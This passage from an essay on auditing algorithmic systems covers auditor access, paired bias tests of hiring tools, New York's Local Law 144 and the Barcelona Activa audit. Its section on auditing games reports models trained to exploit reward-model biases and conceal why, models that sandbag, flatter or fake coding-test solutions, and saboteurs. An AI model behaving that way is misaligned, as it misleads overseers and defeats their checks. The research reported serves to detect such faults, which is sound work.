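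Outside-the-box access mostly saves auditors effort and helps them decide where to focus. Developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work, and an auditor who receives those settings doesn't have to repeat the search. The developer's own test results also show what hasn't been tested yet. Casper and colleagues conclude that published audits should state what access the auditor had, and that anyone who wants closer scrutiny should demand more than black-box access.

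*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer of the risks of deeper access, and show how the system would really behave. An auditor who alters a model's activations, by contrast, may produce a failure that no user's input could cause.

### Leaks and trade secrets

Developers worry that auditors with deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets. Stolen weights could also help people misuse a model. When Google lobbied the EU over its draft AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. It is partly right for learned systems, but the limited value of their source code is a reason for auditors to request the weights and data.

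Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. The technical one is an interface through which auditors can run their analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In one version, auditors write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real model and data. It is hard to decide what the interface may return. A small subset of the weights is unlikely to reveal much, but someone might be able to reconstruct the model from the products of weights and activations. They therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

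The physical safeguard is a secure room at the developer's offices, where auditors can work with the full model. This has been compared to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear facilities. The legal safeguards are modeled on those in finance, where auditors sign confidentiality agreements and American law limits their conflicts of interest and requires them to follow common standards.

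Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk to trade secrets, because rival companies regularly try to hire them. This answers the trade-secret objection well, but the security objection is harder to dismiss, because nobody had yet designed an interface that was at once comprehensive, flexible and secure.

### Games with planted faults

Researchers can measure how much access helps auditors by planting a fault in a model, giving the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and counting how often they find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on made-up documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. One bias favoured recipes with chocolate, and another disfavoured advice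 to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. To succeed, auditors had to discover that the model was exploiting known faults in reward models, not just list its odd behaviours.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams won the game. AI agents later played it in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) and in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's shorter account of the second study, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives its win rates.

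| Auditor | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams, 2025 | Varied tools, including interpretability | 3 of 4 |
| One AI agent, 2025 | Chat, data analysis and interpretability tools | 13% |
| Many AI agents with pooled findings, 2025 | The same | 42% |
| One AI agent, 2026 | A natural language autoencoder, no training data | 12–15% |
| One AI agent, 2026 | Other interpretability tools, no training data | Under 3% |

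The two agent studies used different auditor models, so the 13% and the 12–15% are not directly comparable.

In the earlier work, the training data of one tool, a sparse autoencoder, mattered a great deal. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, some of which people can label. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the 2025 agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training text left out the made-up documents. They suspect that the tool worked largely as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents.

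Their own tool was meant to do without the documents. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and another turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards a close match, measured as

share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

where 1 is a perfect match. The tools they tested reached 0.6 to 0.8. In the game, the texts sometimes described the model's behaviour as a case of "known reward model biases", which was the answer.

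An agent with this tool won at least four times as often as one without it, but it still lost about six games in seven. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. That change may have been justified, but it helped the kind of tool they were testing.

AuditBench tested far more models, 56 in all. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests, into Llama 3.3 70B, using four training recipes for each. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct.

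With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession.

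In one case, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with two black-box tools.

These results count against the simple view that deeper access makes for a better audit. They weaken Casper and colleagues' argument less than they appear to, because the best black-box tools also needed more access than a chat window provides, and a developer would have to grant it. The agent also made poor use of the information it had. For instance, when the internals of one model pointed to programming contests, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed that the model was faking solutions to coding tests. A more capable auditor might learn more from the same readings.

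### False alarms

A fair test of auditors must include harmless models, because an auditor who flags every model will catch every bad one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave five models to a team of three or four auditors. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning they scored below their true ability on some tests, and three were harmless.

The auditors first spent 160 person-hours studying transcripts, prompts and probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly: they missed one sandbagger and labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Coin tosses would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. The probes had correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also responded to harmless oddities in other models, and the auditors struggled to tell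 when to trust them.

Fine-tuning gave the best results. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. Fine-tuning sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing the fault than at identifying which models had it.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier test, in which a person working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteur models and accused neither of the two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

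### How far the tools support a finding

All of these experiments used planted faults, and the results can depend on how researchers plant them. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Four interpretability tools still gave widely different results from one method to another. The tools often did worse when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise, than when they had added it at the end. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that measures of a test model's realism correlate with how easy it is to audit, though it did not show that one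 causes the other.

Natural faults are a harder test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects thousands of unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. In one, Google's model Gemma misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma misread it in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

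Karvonen and colleagues then asked an AI predictor whether particular edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The predictor was no more accurate with any of three tools for reading activations than with the conversation alone. A planted fault is often easy to spot because it shows up in activations as a topic foreign to the conversation, whereas a natural fault usually arises from something already in the conversation. The readings tended to mention both the cause and the behaviour, but those from the natural language autoencoder stated the link between them in only 0.6% of the relevant cases.

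The test covered only causes that someone could check by editing a prompt, but auditors most want to read activations when no such check exists, for example to learn whether a model recognised a safety test without mentioning it. Still, poor results on causes that can be checked are a reason to doubt the method on those that can't.

Anthropic has found practical uses for these tools. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Readings of its activations suggested that it had classed the user as a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues object that another AI model could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Even if they are right, the researchers used the readings only to decide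 where to look, and confirmed the cause by finding the faulty data.

At present, a reading of a model's activations can give auditors something to investigate, but it isn't enough to support a finding. Anthropic warns that its tool's explanations sometimes include invented details, and its researchers look for recurring themes and seek independent confirmation. The experiments support Casper and colleagues' case for access more strongly where auditors used training data or fine-tuning than where they read activations. If a reading of the hiring tool suggested that it had marked an applicant down for being a mother returning to work, an auditor could not report discrimination on that basis, but would have good reason to search the old hiring decisions for the same pattern and to resubmit the application without the career break.

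## Functional audits: testing what a system does

Resubmitting an application with one detail changed is a functional test. Such tests need only black-box access, so outsiders run them far more often than they read code. The name can be confusing because writers on auditing use "functional" (or "functionality") for at least three different tasks.

### Three meanings of "functional"

Mittelstadt describes a functional audit as one that explains and predicts a system's decisions. The explanation need not go deep, and it may be enough to report which features of the data affected a decision. An auditor of the hiring tool, for example, could simply report that an applicant lost points for a two-year career break.

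Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, cite Mittelstadt but define the functionality auditor's job differently. For products built on generative AI (systems that output text, images or code), the auditor checks whether the product's intended purpose is legal and ethical, and whether it fits the uses that the developer of the underlying model had in mind. If the hiring tool were built on a language model whose developer forbids its use in employment decisions, the tool would fail this audit even before it scored any applications. An impact auditor, in the same scheme, ignores design and purpose and looks only at effects. Mökander and colleagues reason that one can understand any system purely through its inputs and outputs, so they assign to impact audits many tests that other writers would call functional.

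Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a survey also called *Auditing Algorithms*, describe an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying a system and observing its outputs in order to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects. This definition is close to the everyday meaning of "test" and covers both function and impact.

The hiring tool could pass in one sense and fail in another. Its purpose, finding people who can do the job, is lawful, and it might give paired applications similar scores, but there might be nobody who could explain why either application scored 61.

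### Chosen inputs and real people

Mittelstadt classes scraping and sock-puppet studies as impact audits because they can reveal a system's problematic effects. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 algorithm audits, treats the same designs as tests of the machine, and excludes studies of how people experience a system because they concern human behaviour. By Bandy's approach, a sock-puppet study is a functional audit in the three-way division.

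The source of an audit's inputs is a better guide to its type than the technique used to send them. A functional test examines behaviour on inputs that the auditor chooses, while an impact audit examines effects on real people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) notes that sock puppets are at best a proxy for what real users do and see, which is a good reason to keep the two apart. The table sorts the common designs by the source of their inputs and gives the main limit that the Institute found in each.

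| Design | What the auditor does | Main limit | Kind of audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Runs a program that clicks through a website and saves what appears | A small change of layout can break the program | Functional if the auditor chose the queries, impact if the pages record what real users got |
| API audit | Sends queries through an interface that the platform provides for programs | The interface may not offer the data the auditor needs | As for scraping |
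| Sock puppets | Runs programs that pose as users | The puppets are not real users | Functional |
| Crowd-sourcing | Recruits real users, who report what they see or install a browser extension | By 2021 auditors had shown it only on desktop computers, so it could miss what people see on phones | Impact if people use the service as usual, functional if the auditor scripts their actions |

Functional tests can still affect real people by accident. Bandy has a separate category, the "carrier puppet", for fake users who change the live system and may pass the effects on to others. If an auditor sent invented applications to a real vacancy and the tool shortlisted only the top 20, some invented applicants might take places from real ones. An auditor who can get a separate copy of the tool should test that instead.

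### A paired test from claim to conclusion

Suppose the supplier says that an applicant's first name never changes the hiring tool's decision. An auditor can turn that into a formula. Write A(x) for the decision on application x. The claim is then

A(x) = A(x′) for any two applications x and x′ that differ only in the first name.

*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) calls this kind of check a "Bobby" audit, after the police officer who tours a district looking for badly parked cars. The rule is exact, so one violation is enough to establish a breach. Many promises are too vague to check this way. An auditor can check that a platform shows no advertisements to children under nine, but can't check that it shows them no shocking videos unless someone first defines "shocking".

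The auditor then builds the pairs by making two copies of each of a few thousand applications, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. It is surprisingly hard to change only the gender, because a name also carries hints about education, income and citizenship (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026, *Before a Human Reads the Name*). Using hundreds of names reduces the effect of any single name's oddities. The test also depends on whether the system detects the cue. Keita and colleagues asked four language models to identify the ethnic background of invented applicants from their full profiles. The models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants, but only 48% of the time for Native American applicants and 8% for White ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. If a model does not detect a cue, a finding that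 the cue makes no difference is very weak evidence that the model treats the groups equally.

Auditors can use real CVs from the web as realistic inputs, but Le Merrer and colleagues warn that a judge might refuse the results if the auditor had no right to use the CVs. Invented data avoids this problem, though they expect a court to give less weight to audits that rely on it.

The auditor submits both copies to the same version of the tool under the same settings, along with some exact duplicates, because a language model can answer identical requests differently. If 2% of the duplicate pairs get different decisions, a 2% disagreement between the male and female copies is no evidence that the name affects the decision.

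When the decisions come back, most pairs will have two acceptances or two rejections, and these carry no information about which name does better. The auditor needs the pairs that split. Let b be the number in which only the man got through and c the number in which only the woman did. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, computes

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

and treats a value above 3.84 as unlikely to be chance, at the usual 5% level. Say that 40 pairs out of 1,000 split, 28 in favour of the man and 12 in favour of the woman. The result is 15² ÷ 40, or about 5.6, so the auditor can report that the tool favours men's names. The gap is only 1.6 percentage points (16 pairs in 1,000), but the test can detect it because everything else in each pair is the same.

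A single pair of inputs that gets different outcomes every time the auditor resubmits it is enough to refute a claim that this never happens, but finding no such pair proves much less. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their dimension. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions can be filled in about a million ways, one with 40 questions about a trillion, and a free-text CV allows vastly more.

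A clean result gives the auditor an upper limit on how often the tool wrongly changes its decision. If it does so in a share p of all pairs, the chance of seeing no such change in N random pairs is (1 − p) to the power N, which drops below 5% once p is larger than about 3/N. After 3,000 clean pairs, the auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the name changes no more than one decision in a thousand. This limit applies only to applications like the ones in the sample.

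### Working out why

A paired test shows that an input affects the output, but not how the system works. To investigate how it works, Le Merrer and colleagues describe a "Sherlock" audit, in which the auditor collects many inputs and outputs, trains a substitute model to imitate the system, and studies the substitute. In one audit of Uber, researchers used several smartphones to record supply, demand, waiting times and surge prices, then fitted three regression models to predict the price multiplier in the next five-minute interval.

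An auditor of the hiring tool could submit the same application with career breaks of 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 months. If the score stays the same up to 12 months and is three points lower at 15, the auditor has found a rule much like the one a code auditor would have read in the source code, though only for the lengths tested.

An operator's explanations can be false, though asking for them would be easier than testing. A hiring tool that marks women down could attach "insufficient experience" to every rejection, which researchers call "fairwashing". Auditors can check for this with another paired test. If changing only the applicant's sex changes the decision, an explanation that leaves out sex is wrong or at least incomplete.

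### Language models as recruiters

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran paired tests on 14 language models. They invented four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs, making 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a telephone interview. Thirteen of the models also judged a second set of 48,048 pairs, which varied sex instead.

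Six of the models show the range of results. A positive race gap means White names did better, and a positive gender gap means men did.

| Model | Interview rate, race test | Race gap, in percentage points (95% interval) | Race pairs that split | Gender gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | 9.5% | −5.80 |
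| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | 7.4% | +0.11 |

For GPT-3.5-turbo, 953 pairs favoured the White name and 443 favoured the Black one, giving a McNemar's test statistic of 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models. The correction is necessary because testing 14 perfectly fair models at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about half the time.

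Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in training after 2023 caused it. They did not test that explanation, and the older generation consists of a single model.

The column of split pairs deserves more attention than it receives. GPT-oss-120b has almost no average race gap, yet it gave the two applicants different answers in more than one in nine pairs. Either particular names matter a great deal and their effects cancel out, or the model's answers are unstable. Testing the model on exact duplicates would help to separate these explanations. Either way, a rejected applicant could fairly complain that the tool is neutral only on average.

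Results also depend on what the auditor asks the model to do. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. As an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more for men on average. In the test by Gao and colleagues, the same model had invited women to interview more often.

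Part of this contrast comes from the design, because Keita and colleagues had also given the men adjectives such as "decisive" and the women adjectives such as "empathetic". When they tested 300 résumés with identical wording for men and women, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary in three of four models acting as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert.

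Other researchers have found either no statistically significant differences or much larger ones. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons in advance, across hiring, lending and medical triage, and changed only the applicants' names. None of the 36 differences remained significant after statistical correction, and asking for a ranking instead of a rating had about as large an effect as the demographic changes did. Karvonen and Marks, whose 2025 study Keita and colleagues cite, found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates once they added realistic context to the prompt.

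An employer therefore learns little about its own hiring tool from a published test of the underlying model. The auditor has to test the tool with the prompt, the type of output and the cut-off that the employer uses.

### The impact ratio and its uncertainty

Paired tests isolate one cue, but regulators often want a single number for how each group fares overall. The usual one is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the reference group, normally the group with the highest rate. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but this four-fifths rule isn't the legal test for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

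Cen and colleagues describe three stages in an American lawsuit over disparate impact, the doctrine for neutral-looking practices with unequal results. An impact ratio is relevant mainly to the first stage, in which the applicant shows that the groups have systematically different outcomes. The employer can answer that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal. The applicant then has to prove that the employer could have met the same goal, without undue hardship, in a less discriminatory way.

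The ratio is also an estimate, and with few applicants it is a rough one. Call the two selection rates p₁ and p₂ and the numbers of applicants n₁ and n₂. A common approximation for the 95% interval multiplies and divides the ratio by e to the power 1.96s, where

s = √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

The hiring tool shortlists 30% of men and 22.5% of women, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.75. With 200 applicants in each group, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm, s, is about 0.17, and the true ratio could plausibly lie between 0.54 and 1.05.

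| Applicants in each group | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.54 to 1.05 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 450 | 0.75 | 0.68 to 0.83 |

The smaller sample cannot rule out equal treatment, which would be a ratio of 1. The larger one can, so the auditor may report a real difference between men and women. But the interval still includes 0.8, and the auditor cannot yet say with the same confidence that the tool falls short of four-fifths. That would take about 5,300 applicants in each group, if the rates stayed the same. (An auditor who recalculates the ratio as applications arrive needs a sequential test, which allows for the repeated looks.)

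A system can discriminate and still have an impact ratio well above the 0.8 threshold. Calculated from the published rates, GPT-3.5-turbo's ratio for Black names is about 0.98, although the paired test leaves almost no doubt that names affected its decisions. Claude 3 Haiku's ratio for men is about 0.79, just below the threshold, because it invited only about a quarter of applicants to interview. At GPT-3.5-turbo's interview rate, the same 5.8-point gap would give a ratio of 0.94. The ratio alone does not show this, so an auditor should also publish the selection rates and the numbers of applicants.

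### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires a bias audit no more than a year old. Employers have to publish only a summary of the audit, and candidates must receive notice of the tool. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it doesn't have to cover age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

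Audits under the law measure impact when they use records of real applicants, but are closer to functional tests when they use "test data" instead.

Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months and judged them inadequate as evaluations of bias. One problem is that, for tools that give scores, the law has auditors report the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, the published ratio is 0.92. But if the employer shortlists only the highest scorers, and these are 300 of the men and 225 of the women, the ratio for shortlisting, which is what matters to applicants, is 0.75.

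Missing data can have a similar effect. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.84. It also selects 8 of 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.71. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for such missing data, they found that many tools could break the four-fifths rule.

Few employers publish an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to applicants. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software counts as an automated employment decision tool, so the others may not have broken the law. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or is not covered by it. *Null Compliance* calls this "null compliance". In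 the published reports, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, but that figure is hard to interpret because an employer with a poor result has good reason to decide that its tool is out of scope.

The city has not closed this gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. It concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, the department found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential ones. The Comptroller's announcement added that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use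 of AI or post an audit, which are the cases where applicants most need help.

### When a passing result misleads

Even a careful, complete test can give false assurance if the standard behind it is loose. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* examines this problem in probabilistic genotyping software, the type of program New York's DNA tool was. Nathaniel Adams, who found the hidden function in that tool, co-wrote the paper. STRmix, a leading program of this type, had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide by March 2025.

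Before a forensic laboratory uses such software on real cases, it has to run its own validation study. One aim is to establish an "operational range", the kinds of sample for which the laboratory has shown acceptable performance. The range depends on factors such as how many people contributed DNA, in what proportions, and the total amount of DNA. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the laboratory's operational range.

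A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for these studies. Adams and four colleagues compared it with five published validation reports and concluded that all five could count as compliant, but that they fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve. It was meant to ensure that laboratories test the whole process, including the analyst, who has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample before the software can run. The reports mostly measured the software alone. Laboratories are also meant to restrict use of the software where it fails, but the reports avoided calling errors failures and set no such limits. They also left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims.

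The laboratories could do all this without breaking a rule, because ASB 018 leaves important terms undefined and often requires a laboratory only to "address" or "consider" an issue. A laboratory can meet some requirements with little or no testing. Courts may still take compliance as a sign of quality. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the judge counted a program's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting its results.

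The study shows that "compliant" can mean much less than a judge or a defendant would assume, although it covers only five reports and doesn't show that the software ever gave a wrong answer. Some systems also behave differently under test than in use, and no wording of a standard can fully prevent this.

The hiring tool needs an operational range as much as the DNA software does. If an auditor has tested it only on applications from office workers, the auditor should say so in the report. Otherwise, an employer who recruits nurses may assume the result applies to nurses too.

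## Impact audits: measuring effects in use

An impact auditor has to study the people who actually applied and find out how the system affected their chances. The auditor has to measure the type, severity and prevalence of the effects, and also decide whose effects to count and what to compare them with.

### Working through the hiring tool

The hiring tool shortlists 300 of every 1,000 men who apply and 225 of every 1,000 women. Before calculating anything else, the auditor lists who the tool might affect and how. Rejected applicants lose the chance of an interview. Women who hear that the employer seldom interviews women may also stop applying, and the tool's records will not include them.

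The auditor then asks for the records. These are most useful with one row per application, showing the date, the vacancy, the version of the tool, the score, the recruiter's decision and the applicant's sex. If the employer also has records of whom it hired and how they did in the job, the auditor will want those too.

The type of effect here is a lost interview. The auditor can find its prevalence by comparing the women's shortlisting rate with the men's. At the men's rate, 300 in every 1,000 women would have been shortlisted instead of 225, so 75 missed out. Severity depends on how likely an interview was to lead to a job. If the employer hires one in five of the people it interviews, 75 lost interviews mean about 15 lost jobs.

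The comparison so far is between women and men, but an auditor can also compare results with and without the tool. If the employer's recruiters had produced an impact ratio of 0.65 without the tool, the tool's 0.75 would be an improvement, even though women would still do worse than men. Comparing only men and women with similar qualifications would answer a different question. The auditor should choose the comparisons before seeing the results, because someone who tries enough of them will eventually find one that looks alarming or reassuring.

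### Equal totals, unequal parts

Suppose another employer's tool shortlists exactly a quarter of men and a quarter of women:

| Type of job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 150 of 500 (30%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Part-time | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 1.50 |
| All jobs | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 1.00 |

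Women lose out in full-time jobs and men in part-time ones, and the two gaps cancel out in the total.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes a real audit in which the overall figures also looked much better than the parts. Galdón-Clavell's company, Eticas, examined the job-matching service of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. The agency's analysts search for candidates with TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send shortlists to employers. The data contain about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so one person can appear many times.

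The auditors divided the process into seven stages and noted what nobody could check at each.

| Stage | What happens | What nobody could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sends in a job description | Whether its requirements are discriminatory, as the agency has no procedure for reviewing them |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes charge of the vacancy | Whether analysts differ in their decisions |
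| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns the requirements into filters and search terms | Which terms the analyst chose |
| 4. Search | TalentClue matches and ranks profiles | How it does so, and which filters the analyst used |
| 5. Results | TalentClue returns the matching profiles | Who was left out |
| 6. Pre-selection | The analyst draws up a shortlist | The reasons for including or rejecting anyone |
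| 7. Handoff | The employer interviews candidates and decides | What happened to the people on the shortlist |

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The difference is not statistically significant, and it works out at an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlisting stage looks different:

| Comparison | Shortlisting rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% and 9.44% | 1.010 |
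| Women and men, €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% and 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Women and men, over €24,000 | 6.74% and 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Women and men, part-time jobs | 12.12% and 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Women and men, full-time jobs | 9.00% and 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Non-binary candidates and men | 3.51% and 11.89% | 0.295 |
| Candidates from other EU countries and from Spain | 5.80% and 10.27% | 0.565 |

Among candidates aged 46 to 55, women's rate was 0.77 times men's. Women's profiles also went to vacancies with lower minimum salaries, by €1,147 on average. These salaries were lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was significant in 12.

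The gaps between men and women in better-paid and full-time jobs are based on large numbers and are very unlikely to be due to chance. Whether a ratio falls just below four-fifths (0.786) or just above it (0.829) matters less, because neither Spanish nor EU law sets such a threshold.

The figure of 0.295 is much less reliable. It comes from 285 entries for non-binary candidates, ten of which led to a place on a shortlist. At the men's rate, about 34 would have. But a standard significance test treats every entry as independent, and the 285 entries could belong to far fewer people, each considered for many vacancies. The agency forwarded no non-binary candidate to an employer in five years, but this could be due to chance. It forwarded only 0.518% of entries even for Spanish candidates, and at that rate 285 entries would produce none almost a quarter of the time. Galdón-Clavell rightly calls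 the finding indicative and asks for more data.

The dataset contains no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, or its searches may have excluded them, since TalentClue lets analysts filter by age and sex. Someone may also have removed these ages from the dataset. This last explanation is hard to dismiss because the group is completely absent, rather than present in low numbers.

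### What the Barcelona auditors could not see

TalentClue's owner did not disclose how the platform matches candidates to searches, what weight it gives to each signal, or the results of any fairness tests it had run. It withheld this information from both the auditors and its own customer, Barcelona Activa, so the agency could not have checked the platform.

Some other information, including the analysts' search terms, was missing because nobody had recorded it. The dataset also contained nothing on candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so the auditors could not compare women with equally qualified men. Country of origin was missing from 14.5% of records and gender from 24.0%. The gender figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's counts of more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which leave fewer than 17,000 of the 497,000 entries without a gender. Both can be right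 only if the 24% refers to something other than entries, such as people.

Because of these gaps, the auditors could not separate three things that could have caused the differences, which were who registered, how TalentClue filtered them, and whom the analysts picked. Galdón-Clavell therefore presents the ratios as differences in outcome and does not attribute them to any one part of the process.

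Galdón-Clavell claims, less cautiously, that a compliance audit of the kind New York City requires would have cleared the system. That claim relies on the near-parity in hiring, which is the weakest figure in the audit because the agency does not systematically collect data on what happens after it sends a shortlist. An auditor who looked at shortlisting would have found a gap between men and women without dividing them into subgroups. In 2017, when the agency shortlisted roughly 18% of candidates, the rate for men was about 6.5 percentage points higher than for women, which implies that the women's rate was around 0.7 times the men's.

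By 2022 the gap had shrunk to 1.3 points, while the overall shortlisting rate had halved to about 9%. The halving alone would have reduced the gap to a little over 3 points, so the ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's must also have improved, to about 0.87. Galdón-Clavell found no record of a retrained model or a deliberate reform that might explain the improvement.

### When cost stood in for need

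Auditors can also reach opposite conclusions from the same people and decisions if they measure different outcomes. The classic example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study of American healthcare by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues.

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose which patients to offer them to. The algorithm in this study gave every patient a risk score. At the hospital where the researchers worked, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and a doctor considered whether to enrol those above the 55th.

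The researchers had the scores, the data behind them and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They tested whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Here R is the risk score, Y is some outcome, and E is the average. If the equation holds, Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average.

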